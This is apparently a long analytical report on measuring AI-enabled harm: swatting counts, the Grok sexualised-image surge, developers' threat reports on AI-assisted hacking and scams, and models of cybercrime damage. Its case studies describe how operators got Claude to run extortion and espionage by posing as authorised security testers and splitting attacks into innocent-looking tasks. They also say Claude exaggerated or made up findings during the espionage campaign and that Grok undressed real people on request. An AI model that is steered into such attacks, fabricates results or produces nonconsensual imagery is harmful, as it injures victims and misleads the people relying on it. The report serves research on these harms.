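The United States has no mandatory national system for recording swatting. In August 2025, an FBI spokesperson said swatting was increasing but gave no number, according to Fox News' *FBI investigates college swatting hoaxes terrorizing campuses across US*. Most published counts come from private groups and individuals. KION, a California broadcaster, reported two of these counts.

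| Counted by | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educator's School Safety Network | False reports of active shooters at schools | 2022–23 school year | More than 446 |
| An individual researcher | Swatting calls to schools and universities | 2023 | 731 |
| Public Safety Threat Alliance | Verified swatting calls to schools | 2023–24 school year | More than 850 |

The rising totals do not establish a trend because the periods overlap and each source counted something different. None of the totals covers private homes, the most common target.

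The Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO, an association of emergency dispatchers, ran a survey from December 2025 to January 2026 to help fill part of the gap. Of 766 respondents, 473 reported one to five incidents at their call centre in the past year, 100 reported six to ten and 68 reported more than ten. Another 65 reported none, and 60 could not say because their centres could not track them. If every respondent came from a different centre, these answers imply at least 1,821 incidents (473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11). The national total could be far higher, but the survey was voluntary, and centres that had experienced hoaxes may have been more likely to respond.

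Much of this information never reaches anyone who could compile it. Only 152 respondents said their centre reported incidents to the FBI, and 277 said no central body tracked their data. Agencies also lack a common definition of swatting, and many file the calls under headings such as "false alarm".

The figures for AI voices are even less reliable. The survey report gives 262 encounters with them, about a third of the number of respondents, while KBIA reports that 14% of dispatchers were targeted with AI tools. The 14% might be a share of all the techniques that respondents named, but neither source explains the difference. Dispatchers were also judging by ear, and the signs they described were a robotic tone, flat delivery and odd phrasing. They could have mistaken a nervous teenager reading from a script for an AI voice, or missed the best synthetic voices, which APCO's chief executive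 says don't sound like that.

### The Grok images

Much stronger evidence that AI can multiply abuse comes from pictures. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. They needed only a photo and a short request, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine.

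They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covered 11 days and used a broader definition that included men and children. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

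AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analysed about 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave an early estimate of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, while the Center's estimate works out at 190 a minute. The lower figure was a deliberately cautious count of the images that one company observed on 31 December, when the surge was just beginning.

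The large estimates are based on what the images show, so they probably include some that the people in them wanted. They also don't count the users who made the requests or the people shown. The number of users matters because a few thousand obsessive users would call for a different response than a million casual ones. The victims ranged from actors and influencers to ordinary users. One was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, who said in a video reported by DW that Grok had "involuntarily undressed" her.

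On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. This fits the idea that cost deters abuse even when nobody profits from it. However, paying also gives X a record of the user, so fear of being identified may have mattered as much as the fee. About a week later, X said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing, but users could still generate sexual content privately through Grok's app and website.

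Other tools could already make fake nudes before Grok did. Conger and colleagues mention a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos in 2023. A test only for new dangers might therefore have missed this problem in Grok, but a basic content test of whether it would undress a real person would have exposed it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them. The act requires large platforms to assess their own risks, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

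Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, which was still unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom announced in October that it had gathered extensive evidence on X and would decide whether the company had broken the law. Gaps in the law prevented Ofcom from investigating the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, but the company agreed to restrict that service after talks with the regulator. The investigations have taken far longer than the abuse, most of which took place in less than two weeks.

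### Abuse aimed at one person

There is much less evidence that people are using AI to run sustained campaigns against individuals. In early 2023, Vice reported that someone had harassed several voice actors by publishing AI-generated speech containing their home addresses. This case doesn't show how many messages one person could send or how long the abuse could continue.

Outsiders may also be unable to investigate such harassment. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from researching it.

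An assessment of this harm would need to record how many messages each victim received, as well as the total, because the harm from each message depends on how many others the same person has received. Multiplying the total by an average loss would miss this. A thousand abusive messages could drive one person out of her job, but if they were spread across a thousand people, each might be forgotten within a day. A person who receives many messages may also have to read all of them in case one contains a serious threat.

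### One death or thousands of lockdowns

By April 2024, at least two people had died because of swatting calls, one shot by police and the other from a heart attack (The Week, 2024). Suppose one hoax call leads to a death and 3,000 others each lock down a school for an hour. A cost-imposition ratio based on police time would probably rank the fatal call below any one of the lockdowns, because sending a few officers to a house uses less police time than sending dozens to a campus.

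Putting a price on life can reverse the ranking. At $10 million for a life and $10,000 for a lockdown, one death equals 1,000 lockdowns, so the 3,000 lockdowns would be worse. If a lockdown costs only $2,000, they would be less bad than the death. The ranking depends almost entirely on the prices the analyst chooses. Reporting deaths, hours of lockdown and hours of emergency service separately, as Kaplan and Garrick did with lives and property, would at least keep that choice visible.

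The same kind of call can cause both harms, although a death is unlikely. If one call in 5,000 were fatal, a tool that led to 5,000 extra calls would be expected to cause one death as well as the lockdowns. Nobody knows the real rate, because the number of calls is unknown. It is probably higher for private homes, where officers arrive expecting violence and the residents don't know why the police have come. Torswats charged $50 to send police to a home, less than it charged to close a school, so the cheaper hoax may also have been more likely to kill someone. A combined count of both hoaxes would not show a shift from schools to homes.

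A threshold based on money would capture very little of this harm. Even at $10,000 each, 850 school hoaxes would cost $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The threshold would not count the children's fear. If each hoax made 500 pupils miss an hour of lessons, pupils would lose 425,000 hours in total, but the schools would pay their teachers the same as on any other day. Police forces likewise pay the officers on duty whether or not a call is genuine. The Justice Department noted that Filion's calls made officers and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies. If an ambulance reached someone else late as a result, the financial accounts would not link that harm to the hoax.

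### What did AI change?

Callers managed without AI. In 2020, Kya Nelson and his accomplices sent police to strangers' homes across nine states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wisconsin man behind ‘swatting’ scheme using hacked doorbell cameras gets 44 months* (2025). The Purgatory caller used his own voice, and even Torswats claimed to have gone back to using their own voice for at least one call. If a person can make 25 calls in a day, as Filion or his associate boasted, having to do the talking does little to limit the number of calls.

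A more convincing voice may not raise the success rate much either. Officials of APCO and of NENA, another association that represents dispatchers, said in KBIA's report that dispatchers will always send help to a reported life-or-death emergency, even if there are signs of a hoax. A better voice might still help some callers, since GPAHE found that several police departments in Michigan had recognised the Purgatory caller's reports as false. But his story may have given him away rather than his voice, in which case an AI voice alone would not have helped.

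Prices also suggest that swatters charge mainly for the risk and for their willingness to carry out the attack. Torswats charged $50 to $75 in 2023, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance gave the same range as an average in 2026, even though synthetic speech had become cheaper and better in the meantime. If producing the voice had been a large part of the cost, competition should have pushed the price down. This evidence is weak, because the newer figure may come from old price lists.

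AI could still change swatting in two ways. If software does the talking, callers may be less afraid of being recognised, which might tempt people who would never have made the call themselves. Software could also hold many conversations at once, which a person can't do, and this could strain emergency services' limited number of dispatchers and officers. None of the documented cases shows an operator making simultaneous calls this way.

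The change is much easier to see with the Grok images. People who wanted a fake nude of someone they knew used to have to find a specialised tool or forum. Grok let them make one in an app they already used, at first for free, and published the result for them.

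## New ability or greater efficiency: what developers' threat reports show

People could make fake nudes before Grok, and criminals could break into companies before they had AI agents. AI developers make a similar point in their threat reports, which describe misuse of their models that they have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that attackers were making their existing operations more efficient "rather than building new workflows around AI". AI may still have added considerable risk if greater efficiency means more attacks.

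AI gives attackers a new ability if it lets them do something they couldn't do before, and an efficiency gain if it lets them carry out an attack they could already carry out, but faster or more cheaply. The same change can be both, depending on the attacker. Suppose a break-in takes five skilled people a month, at $3,000 each, and AI lets one person do it alone in the same time. For the group, labour costs fall from $15,000 to $3,000, which is an efficiency gain. For someone who couldn't have recruited four partners, the same break-in is a new ability.

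Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gives a real example. North Korea places workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, and their salaries help pay for its weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without its model, Claude, yet kept their jobs. Each worker had gained a new ability, while the regime could now staff an existing scheme with less training. Anthropic thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once, but does not say how many jobs they hold.

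The same report describes a ransomware seller in Britain who sold the software for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without AI. This was a new ability for the seller, but buyers could already get ransomware elsewhere, so they gained one more supplier. Anthropic does not report how many copies the seller sold.

### What the companies counted

OpenAI counts networks, meaning groups of accounts that work on the same operation. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 of them. The June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases, including scams, comment spam and deceptive employment schemes.

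OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. In one, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to fraud, and they used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. The other was a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. A chatbot greeted the men, and staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay. The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as analysing accounts and writing daily reports on their victims. OpenAI concluded that AI-written content did not determine how well an operation did. Paid advertisements seem to have brought in many of the dating scam's targets.

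Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

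Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their actions carry more risk. Their data cannot establish the first claim, because they studied only those accounts banned by Anthropic that they had enough detail about. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Their risk score also adds up the threat an attacker poses, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly without any known victims.

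Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and political influence. For hacking, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. It found no hacking operation that depended on an entirely new technique, but concluded that "the economics of the attacks have changed". It argues that AI lowers attackers' costs while possible gains stay about the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. Anthropic can watch attackers at work, but it publishes no costs or earnings for these operations, so this break-even argument is still an inference.

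Whether these attacks used anything new also depends on how broadly one defines a technique. A politically motivated hacker used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites. In one month, a Chinese-speaking group's automated system found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. Exploiting software flaws is an old technique, even when the flaws themselves are new.

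By 2026, some criminals had built whole operations around AI, something OpenAI had generally not seen the year before. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Matching that output by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours a day. The company still paid people to make video calls, which the personas could not do.

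Google can see misuse of its own models and the break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates. Its DeepMind researchers and threat intelligence group, like Anthropic, have drawn conclusions mostly about the speed and scale of attacks rather than new abilities.

Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* is less informative on this point, because its best-known phishing figures come from Heiding and colleagues' trial. But Microsoft can sometimes confirm an AI company's findings. In July 2026, it described a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage group that used Claude had attacked hotel guests this way.

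### One operator and 17 organisations

The extortion case in Anthropic's August 2025 report is the clearest early example of one person doing a team's work. A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

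The criminal told the model which methods to prefer and claimed that the work was authorised security testing. The model scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped to break into networks, and extracted and sorted the data. It then analysed victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote a different note for each victim, with threats based on the regulations in that victim's industry. The criminal was using AI to extort real organisations, whereas Carlini and colleagues had tested whether it could find blackmail material in old Enron emails.

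The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, with a few higher. If all 17 organisations had received a demand in that range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, so this total does not measure the harm. The victims would also have had to investigate the break-ins, and people whose medical records were stolen may have been harmed even if the criminal earned nothing.

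Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of an entire criminal team. The case supports this, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks AI made possible. In an invented example, AI made 15 of them possible if the criminal could have attacked two organisations a month without it, but only seven if the criminal could have hired help and attacked ten. The criminal also supplied some of the methods, so the case doesn't show what a complete beginner could have done.

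### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the success rate was roughly 15%.

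The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude instances carried them out against several targets at once. People mostly stepped in to approve important decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw or which data to take.

| Stage in Anthropic's examples | Claude's time | Human time |
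|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but it cannot see work that the operators did without Claude, so the true share may be lower. If people did only 10–20% of the work and nothing else limited them, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions.

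Errors would reduce that gain. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. If AI cut the human work per intrusion from ten hours to one, the same staff could run ten times as many intrusions. Spending another hour on each to check false claims would reduce that to five times as many. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but does not give an error rate.

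GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Guru and colleagues gave the group the highest possible risk score, although it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Unlike those accounts, it had software that let the model link the steps of an attack without waiting for a person. Testing each technique on its own would not have revealed this difference.

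For a well-resourced state group, most of this was probably an efficiency gain, since it could have hired more hackers. Anthropic warned that groups with less money and experience might now be able to run similar campaigns, which for them would be a new ability. Its September 2026 report gives some support to that warning. The hacktivist, working alone with stolen access to AI models, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group, which targeted about 50 organisations, were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company.

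### If the attacks are not new, is the added risk small?

The argument that AI adds little risk unless it provides new abilities can be set out in four steps:

1. AI helps people carry out attacks that someone could already carry out.
2. Each attack does about as much harm as it did before.
3. The number of successful attacks stays about the same.
4. So AI adds little harm.

The threat reports mostly support the first step. The second is plausible for many attacks, though tailored extortion might get more money from each victim. The third does not follow from the other two, and it is wrong if the number of successful attacks rises. A gang that carries out three times as many successful attacks does three times the harm, even if no attack is new or more severe.

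The argument also confuses what someone could do with what this particular attacker could do. The fact that a state agency could already run a campaign is not reassuring if a student now can. OpenAI's definition of a "net new" outcome avoids this mistake because it depends on who the attacker is. Several of the operations in these reports might be new by that definition, although most would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

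Knowing that an attack is familiar is still useful, because existing defences may work against it. Updating software protects against a known flaw whether a person or an AI agent tries to exploit it. But speed can weaken some defences. The Russian group that spied on hotel guests had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild it until it went undetected. Attackers already rebuilt malware in this way, but automating the work makes each new detection rule less of an obstacle.

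### What attackers do with the time they save

Defenders of the argument can reply that efficiency does not have to lead to more attacks. A criminal who finishes early may take the afternoon off, and a gang may dismiss staff and keep the same number of victims. If s is the share of human work that AI removes from each attack and r is the share of the saved time that attackers spend on further attacks, then

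attacks with AI = attacks without AI × (1 + r × s / (1 − s))

This assumes that labour is what limits the number of attacks. If AI removes 80% of the work, attackers who reinvest all the time they save can carry out five times as many attacks as before. Those who reinvest a quarter of it can carry out twice as many, and those who reinvest none will carry out no more. The threat reports contain estimates of s for a few operations, but none of r.

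Whether greater efficiency leads to more attacks probably depends heavily on the attacker's motive. A spy agency that wants one ministry's emails gains little from a thousand extra victims, whereas a fraud gang gains from every extra victim it can collect money from. Scam centres also have staff and quotas, so their managers are likely to use any time saved to run more scams. The formula leaves out newcomers, who are a separate source of attacks.

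Many of the reported influence operations also reached few people. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of this. The operations that reached the most people used state radio and television. OpenAI likewise found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular. These operations were limited by their access to an audience rather than their capacity to write, so cheaper writing achieved little.

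This is good evidence against equating output with harm, but it applies less to hacking and fraud. The dating apps' operators, for example, easily found people to talk to. Anthropic also stopped several influence operations before they had built an audience, which partly explains their small reach.

### What the reports leave out

The operations in these reports are much better documented than the harm they did.

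| Operation | Reported scale | Reported financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | At least 17 organisations in a month | None, only ransom demands |
| GTG-1002, espionage | About 30 targets, a handful breached | None |
| Hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | None |
| Dating apps | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | None |
| Fake dating agency | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified |

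The last figure comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not check it. Developers usually cannot follow an operation outside their own service. For example, they cannot see the victim's bank account and may not know whether a threat worked.

A developer also sees only its own users, and can report only those it catches. The reports could therefore understate misuse, because careless attackers are easier to catch and developers cannot see people who run models on their own computers. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that those in its September 2026 report were the most notable and novel, not typical. Readers who treat them as typical will overestimate how capable most AI-assisted criminals are. Developers have commercial reasons to appear vigilant, and dramatic cases advertise their models' capabilities.

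An account's misuse of a model also does not prove that the model made a difference. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI later saw status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort seems to have involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so the people behind it had other ways to get the work done.

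### What criminals say to each other

Criminal forums provide evidence that does not come from AI companies. Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have found only limited adoption of AI on these forums. Beginners go there for tools and advice, so we would expect more sign of AI use if it had already turned large numbers of them into capable hackers. The finding helps correct the impression left by the most striking cases in developers' reports.

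Forum posts don't reflect every user, though. The scam-centre workers who told Gressel and colleagues about their daily use of ChatGPT would have had little reason to discuss it on a hacking forum. The British ransomware seller did advertise on forums, but customers could use the product without knowing that AI had written it. Older posts also provide little evidence about the agents that attackers were using in 2026.

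Attacks can also rise sharply when few criminals adopt AI, if those few account for most of the volume, as the top affiliates did in spam. Suppose that 1,000 criminals each carry out ten attacks a year, or 10,000 in total. If 20 of them adopt AI and each carries out 500, the total rises to 19,800. A survey of these criminals would find that only 2% had adopted AI, although the number of attacks had nearly doubled.

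## Adding up harm: attack volume, success rates and victim pools

Threat reports can show how many organisations one criminal attacked, but not how much all such attacks cost the world in a year. Researchers have tried to estimate that total by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the loss per success. Their work helps identify which assumptions matter most, but the totals are very uncertain, and official figures on losses are too rough to check them.

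### Nine attack scenarios

Murray and colleagues built the most detailed of these models. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. They applied the same identity to each.

To estimate an attack's probability of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or stealing login details. They generally included an objective only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They multiplied the chances of success at each objective, given success at the one before, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it works 33% of the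 time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

The researchers first estimated each factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help, mostly from data on past attacks. Nobody has measured how AI changes these factors, so they used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as a stand-in. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each factor assuming attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two, then revised their answers after discussing them. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the yearly damage. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates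 Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

The method takes a lot of expert time. One scenario, ransomware against small firms, required 50 estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The AI estimates are therefore least reliable for the factors that matter most to a study of attack volume.

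With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, and the number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft. But neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the phishing result relies on using hacking puzzles to guess how well AI would help someone deceive people.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. The AI estimators reasoned that more attempts would make arrest more likely and that attackers would lack the infrastructure for them. The PaperCut campaign gives some reason to doubt this, since a single operator broke into hundreds of organisations within days.

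In the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The AI estimators did expect AI tools to get in the way of some skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how the model calculates averages. For quantities, it uses

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the best guess is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 1 to 100, and the average is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attacks. Murray and colleagues found that the AI estimators often narrowed ranges in this way.

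The researchers also estimated the risk from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and it was significantly higher still. Such performance is no longer remote for one of them, Cybench, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94% of its attempts in July 2026.

### The expected damage from worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines one type of attack in more depth. A worm is malware that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either might have caused $100 billion. Worms are a concern for peak-capability assessment, but the study is also relevant to smaller attacks because they turn a possible test result into an estimate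 of yearly damage.

Halstead and Righetti identify the bottleneck as what they call elite exploits, which work on more than 10 million computers, give the attacker a high degree of control and require no action by the victim. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, and 17 to 21 people responded in each round. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

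Based on the survey, the study estimates that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If these are the hackers in question, between 2,500 and 25,000 people would gain the ability. Most would presumably never use it. If one in 1,000 did, there would be about 3 to 25 new attackers, or 25 to 250 if one in 100 did. A capability test can help estimate how many people could build a worm, but not how many would want to release one.

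Halstead and Righetti's model, which combines ability, willingness and damage, implies that this level of AI help would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked respondents directly about total damage from all worms in 2026. The median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled.

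These estimates assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti present them as a guide to the order of magnitude, and the survey is too small to support anything more precise. The surveys took place between July 2025 and January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are too late.

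### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

Asking experts directly how much damage a model would cause in a year might be better than multiplying separate factors. Experts who estimate the total can account for new attackers, improved defenses and government intervention, which a fixed formula may leave out. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, and multiplying the factors for them hides that disagreement.

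On the other hand, narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts who give different totals may have been imagining different attacks, and a single total doesn't show which safeguard would reduce it most. Halstead and Righetti asked for both narrow estimates and a total, which seems best while nobody knows which is more accurate. Their two results are not directly comparable, because one covers only the first worm and the other covers all worms.

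Separating the first worm from the rest made sense because owners would hurry to install the fix after a major attack, so a second worm using the same flaw could infect far fewer computers. Multiplying the damage from the first worm by the number of worms would therefore overstate the total. Estimates for much smaller attacks have the same problem.

### Running out of victims

Suppose each scam message has a 5% chance of catching a susceptible person, and nobody falls for the scam twice. After n messages to each person, the share of people caught is

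1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

| Messages per person | Plain multiplication | Share actually caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 40 | 200% | 87% |

Doubling the messages per person from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of victims by only 1.6, and doubling them again multiplies it by less than 1.4. The gains shrink because scammers are using up the victim pool, the people they can reach who are susceptible to the scam. Plain multiplication works well when each person receives very few messages, because going from one message to two nearly doubles the number of victims.

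The total number of attempts is not enough to estimate harm. If scammers send 200 million messages to 200 million susceptible people, they deceive 10 million. If they send the same number to 10 million susceptible people, at 20 each, they deceive 6.4 million.

People also differ in how easily they are fooled, so attackers run out of potential victims sooner. Suppose half of these people have a 10% chance of falling for each message and the other half never do. The average for a first message is still 5%, but 10 messages each would fool 33% of the whole group and 20 would fool 44%, so doubling the volume raises the number of victims by only about a third.

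But an estimate that holds the victim pool fixed would miss two effects. Victims of one fraud can become targets for another, as when scammers posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. AI can also enlarge the pool by letting scammers work in languages they don't speak.

### Attacks that succeed or fail together

The formula treats every message as having an independent chance of success, but messages from one campaign often share their wording, sender and software. If a filter recognises the first, it will probably block the rest.

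If each message succeeds or fails independently, a campaign of 10,000 messages with an average success rate of 1% will nearly always catch between 80 and 120 people. If filters instead block the entire campaign four times out of five, and 5% of recipients fall for it when they don't, the average is still 100 victims, but most campaigns catch nobody and the rest catch about 500 people. A researcher who observed only three such campaigns would have about an even chance of seeing no victims.

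The same problem arises when analysts average different kinds of target together. In an invented example, criminals make 900 attacks on households, with a 1% success rate and $1,000 at stake in each, and 100 attacks on firms, with a 10% success rate and $100,000 at stake in each. The expected harm is about $1 million, nearly all of it to firms. But multiplying the 1,000 attacks by the average success rate (1.9%) and the average amount at stake ($10,900) gives only about $207,000. Analysts can avoid this error by calculating the expected harm from each kind of attack separately and then adding the results.

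### When an attack starts to pay

Profit affects how many attacks an attacker chooses to make. If each victim of the earlier scam with the 5% success rate is worth $100, the first message to each person brings in $5 on average. An attacker motivated by money would send no messages if each cost $5.10, but would send one to everybody if each cost $4.90.

Each further message brings in 5% less than the one before, because some people have already become victims. It is worth sending each person 10 messages at $3 each, or 20 at $1.85. A 4% fall in cost can start a crime that did not exist before, while a later fall of 38% raises the number of victims only 1.6 times. Someone who assumed that the next price cut would have the same effect as the last could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

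Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the success rate and the damage, so in their models a more profitable attack does not automatically attract more attackers. In practice it probably would, at least until criminals ran short of victims or ways to collect the money.

New attackers may also behave differently from the old ones. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that crime sold as a service increased both the number of cybercriminals and the number of attacks. They also write that cybercriminals used to avoid causing death or injury because it attracted the police, but that shutting down essential services such as hospitals has become common. If cheap AI tools bring in people with fewer scruples, the loss per successful attack could rise along with the number of attempts.

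### Replaced crimes and better defences

Some AI-assisted crime will replace older crime instead of adding to it, so only part of it counts as harm attributable to AI. Tracking only one kind of attack can also mislead, because criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both locking victims' files and stealing data, now increasingly just steals data. Anyone counting only locked files would mistake that change for a fall in crime.

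Defenders change their methods too. Between 1998 and 2005, according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security has since made this much harder. A 2005 forecast that extended the trend would have been far too high.

The harm done in the meantime depends on how long defenders take to adapt. Suppose a type of attack costs victims $100 million a month, and AI triples both the number of attempts and the losses. If defenders need three months to bring losses back to normal, the yearly harm rises from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, an increase of 50%, compared with 200% if they never adapt. If the victims who bear a fifth of the losses cannot afford better defences, the yearly harm rises by 80%, and half of the increase falls on them.

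Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, raise the same concern about real defences. Large firms and rich countries account for most cybersecurity spending, so AI could improve defence on average while smaller firms, hospitals and poorer countries suffer more attacks. They also accept that AI might reduce cybercrime overall. Neither their study nor the one by Murray and colleagues estimates AI's net effect on cybercrime.

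### The $500 billion baseline

To judge how much a given percentage increase would matter, analysts need to know what cybercrime already costs. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates for GovAI and found that published totals ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* describes an unsuccessful attempt to find out how the popular figure of trillions was calculated. Some of the highest totals come from RAND models that estimate what attackers could destroy rather than what they do destroy. One of these models treats every asset, including cornfields, as vulnerable to cyberattack.

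Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes both hacking and online fraud, and has three parts:

- about $200 billion in losses and recovery costs for businesses and public bodies
- about $200 billion in direct losses for individuals
- about $100 billion in spending on prevention

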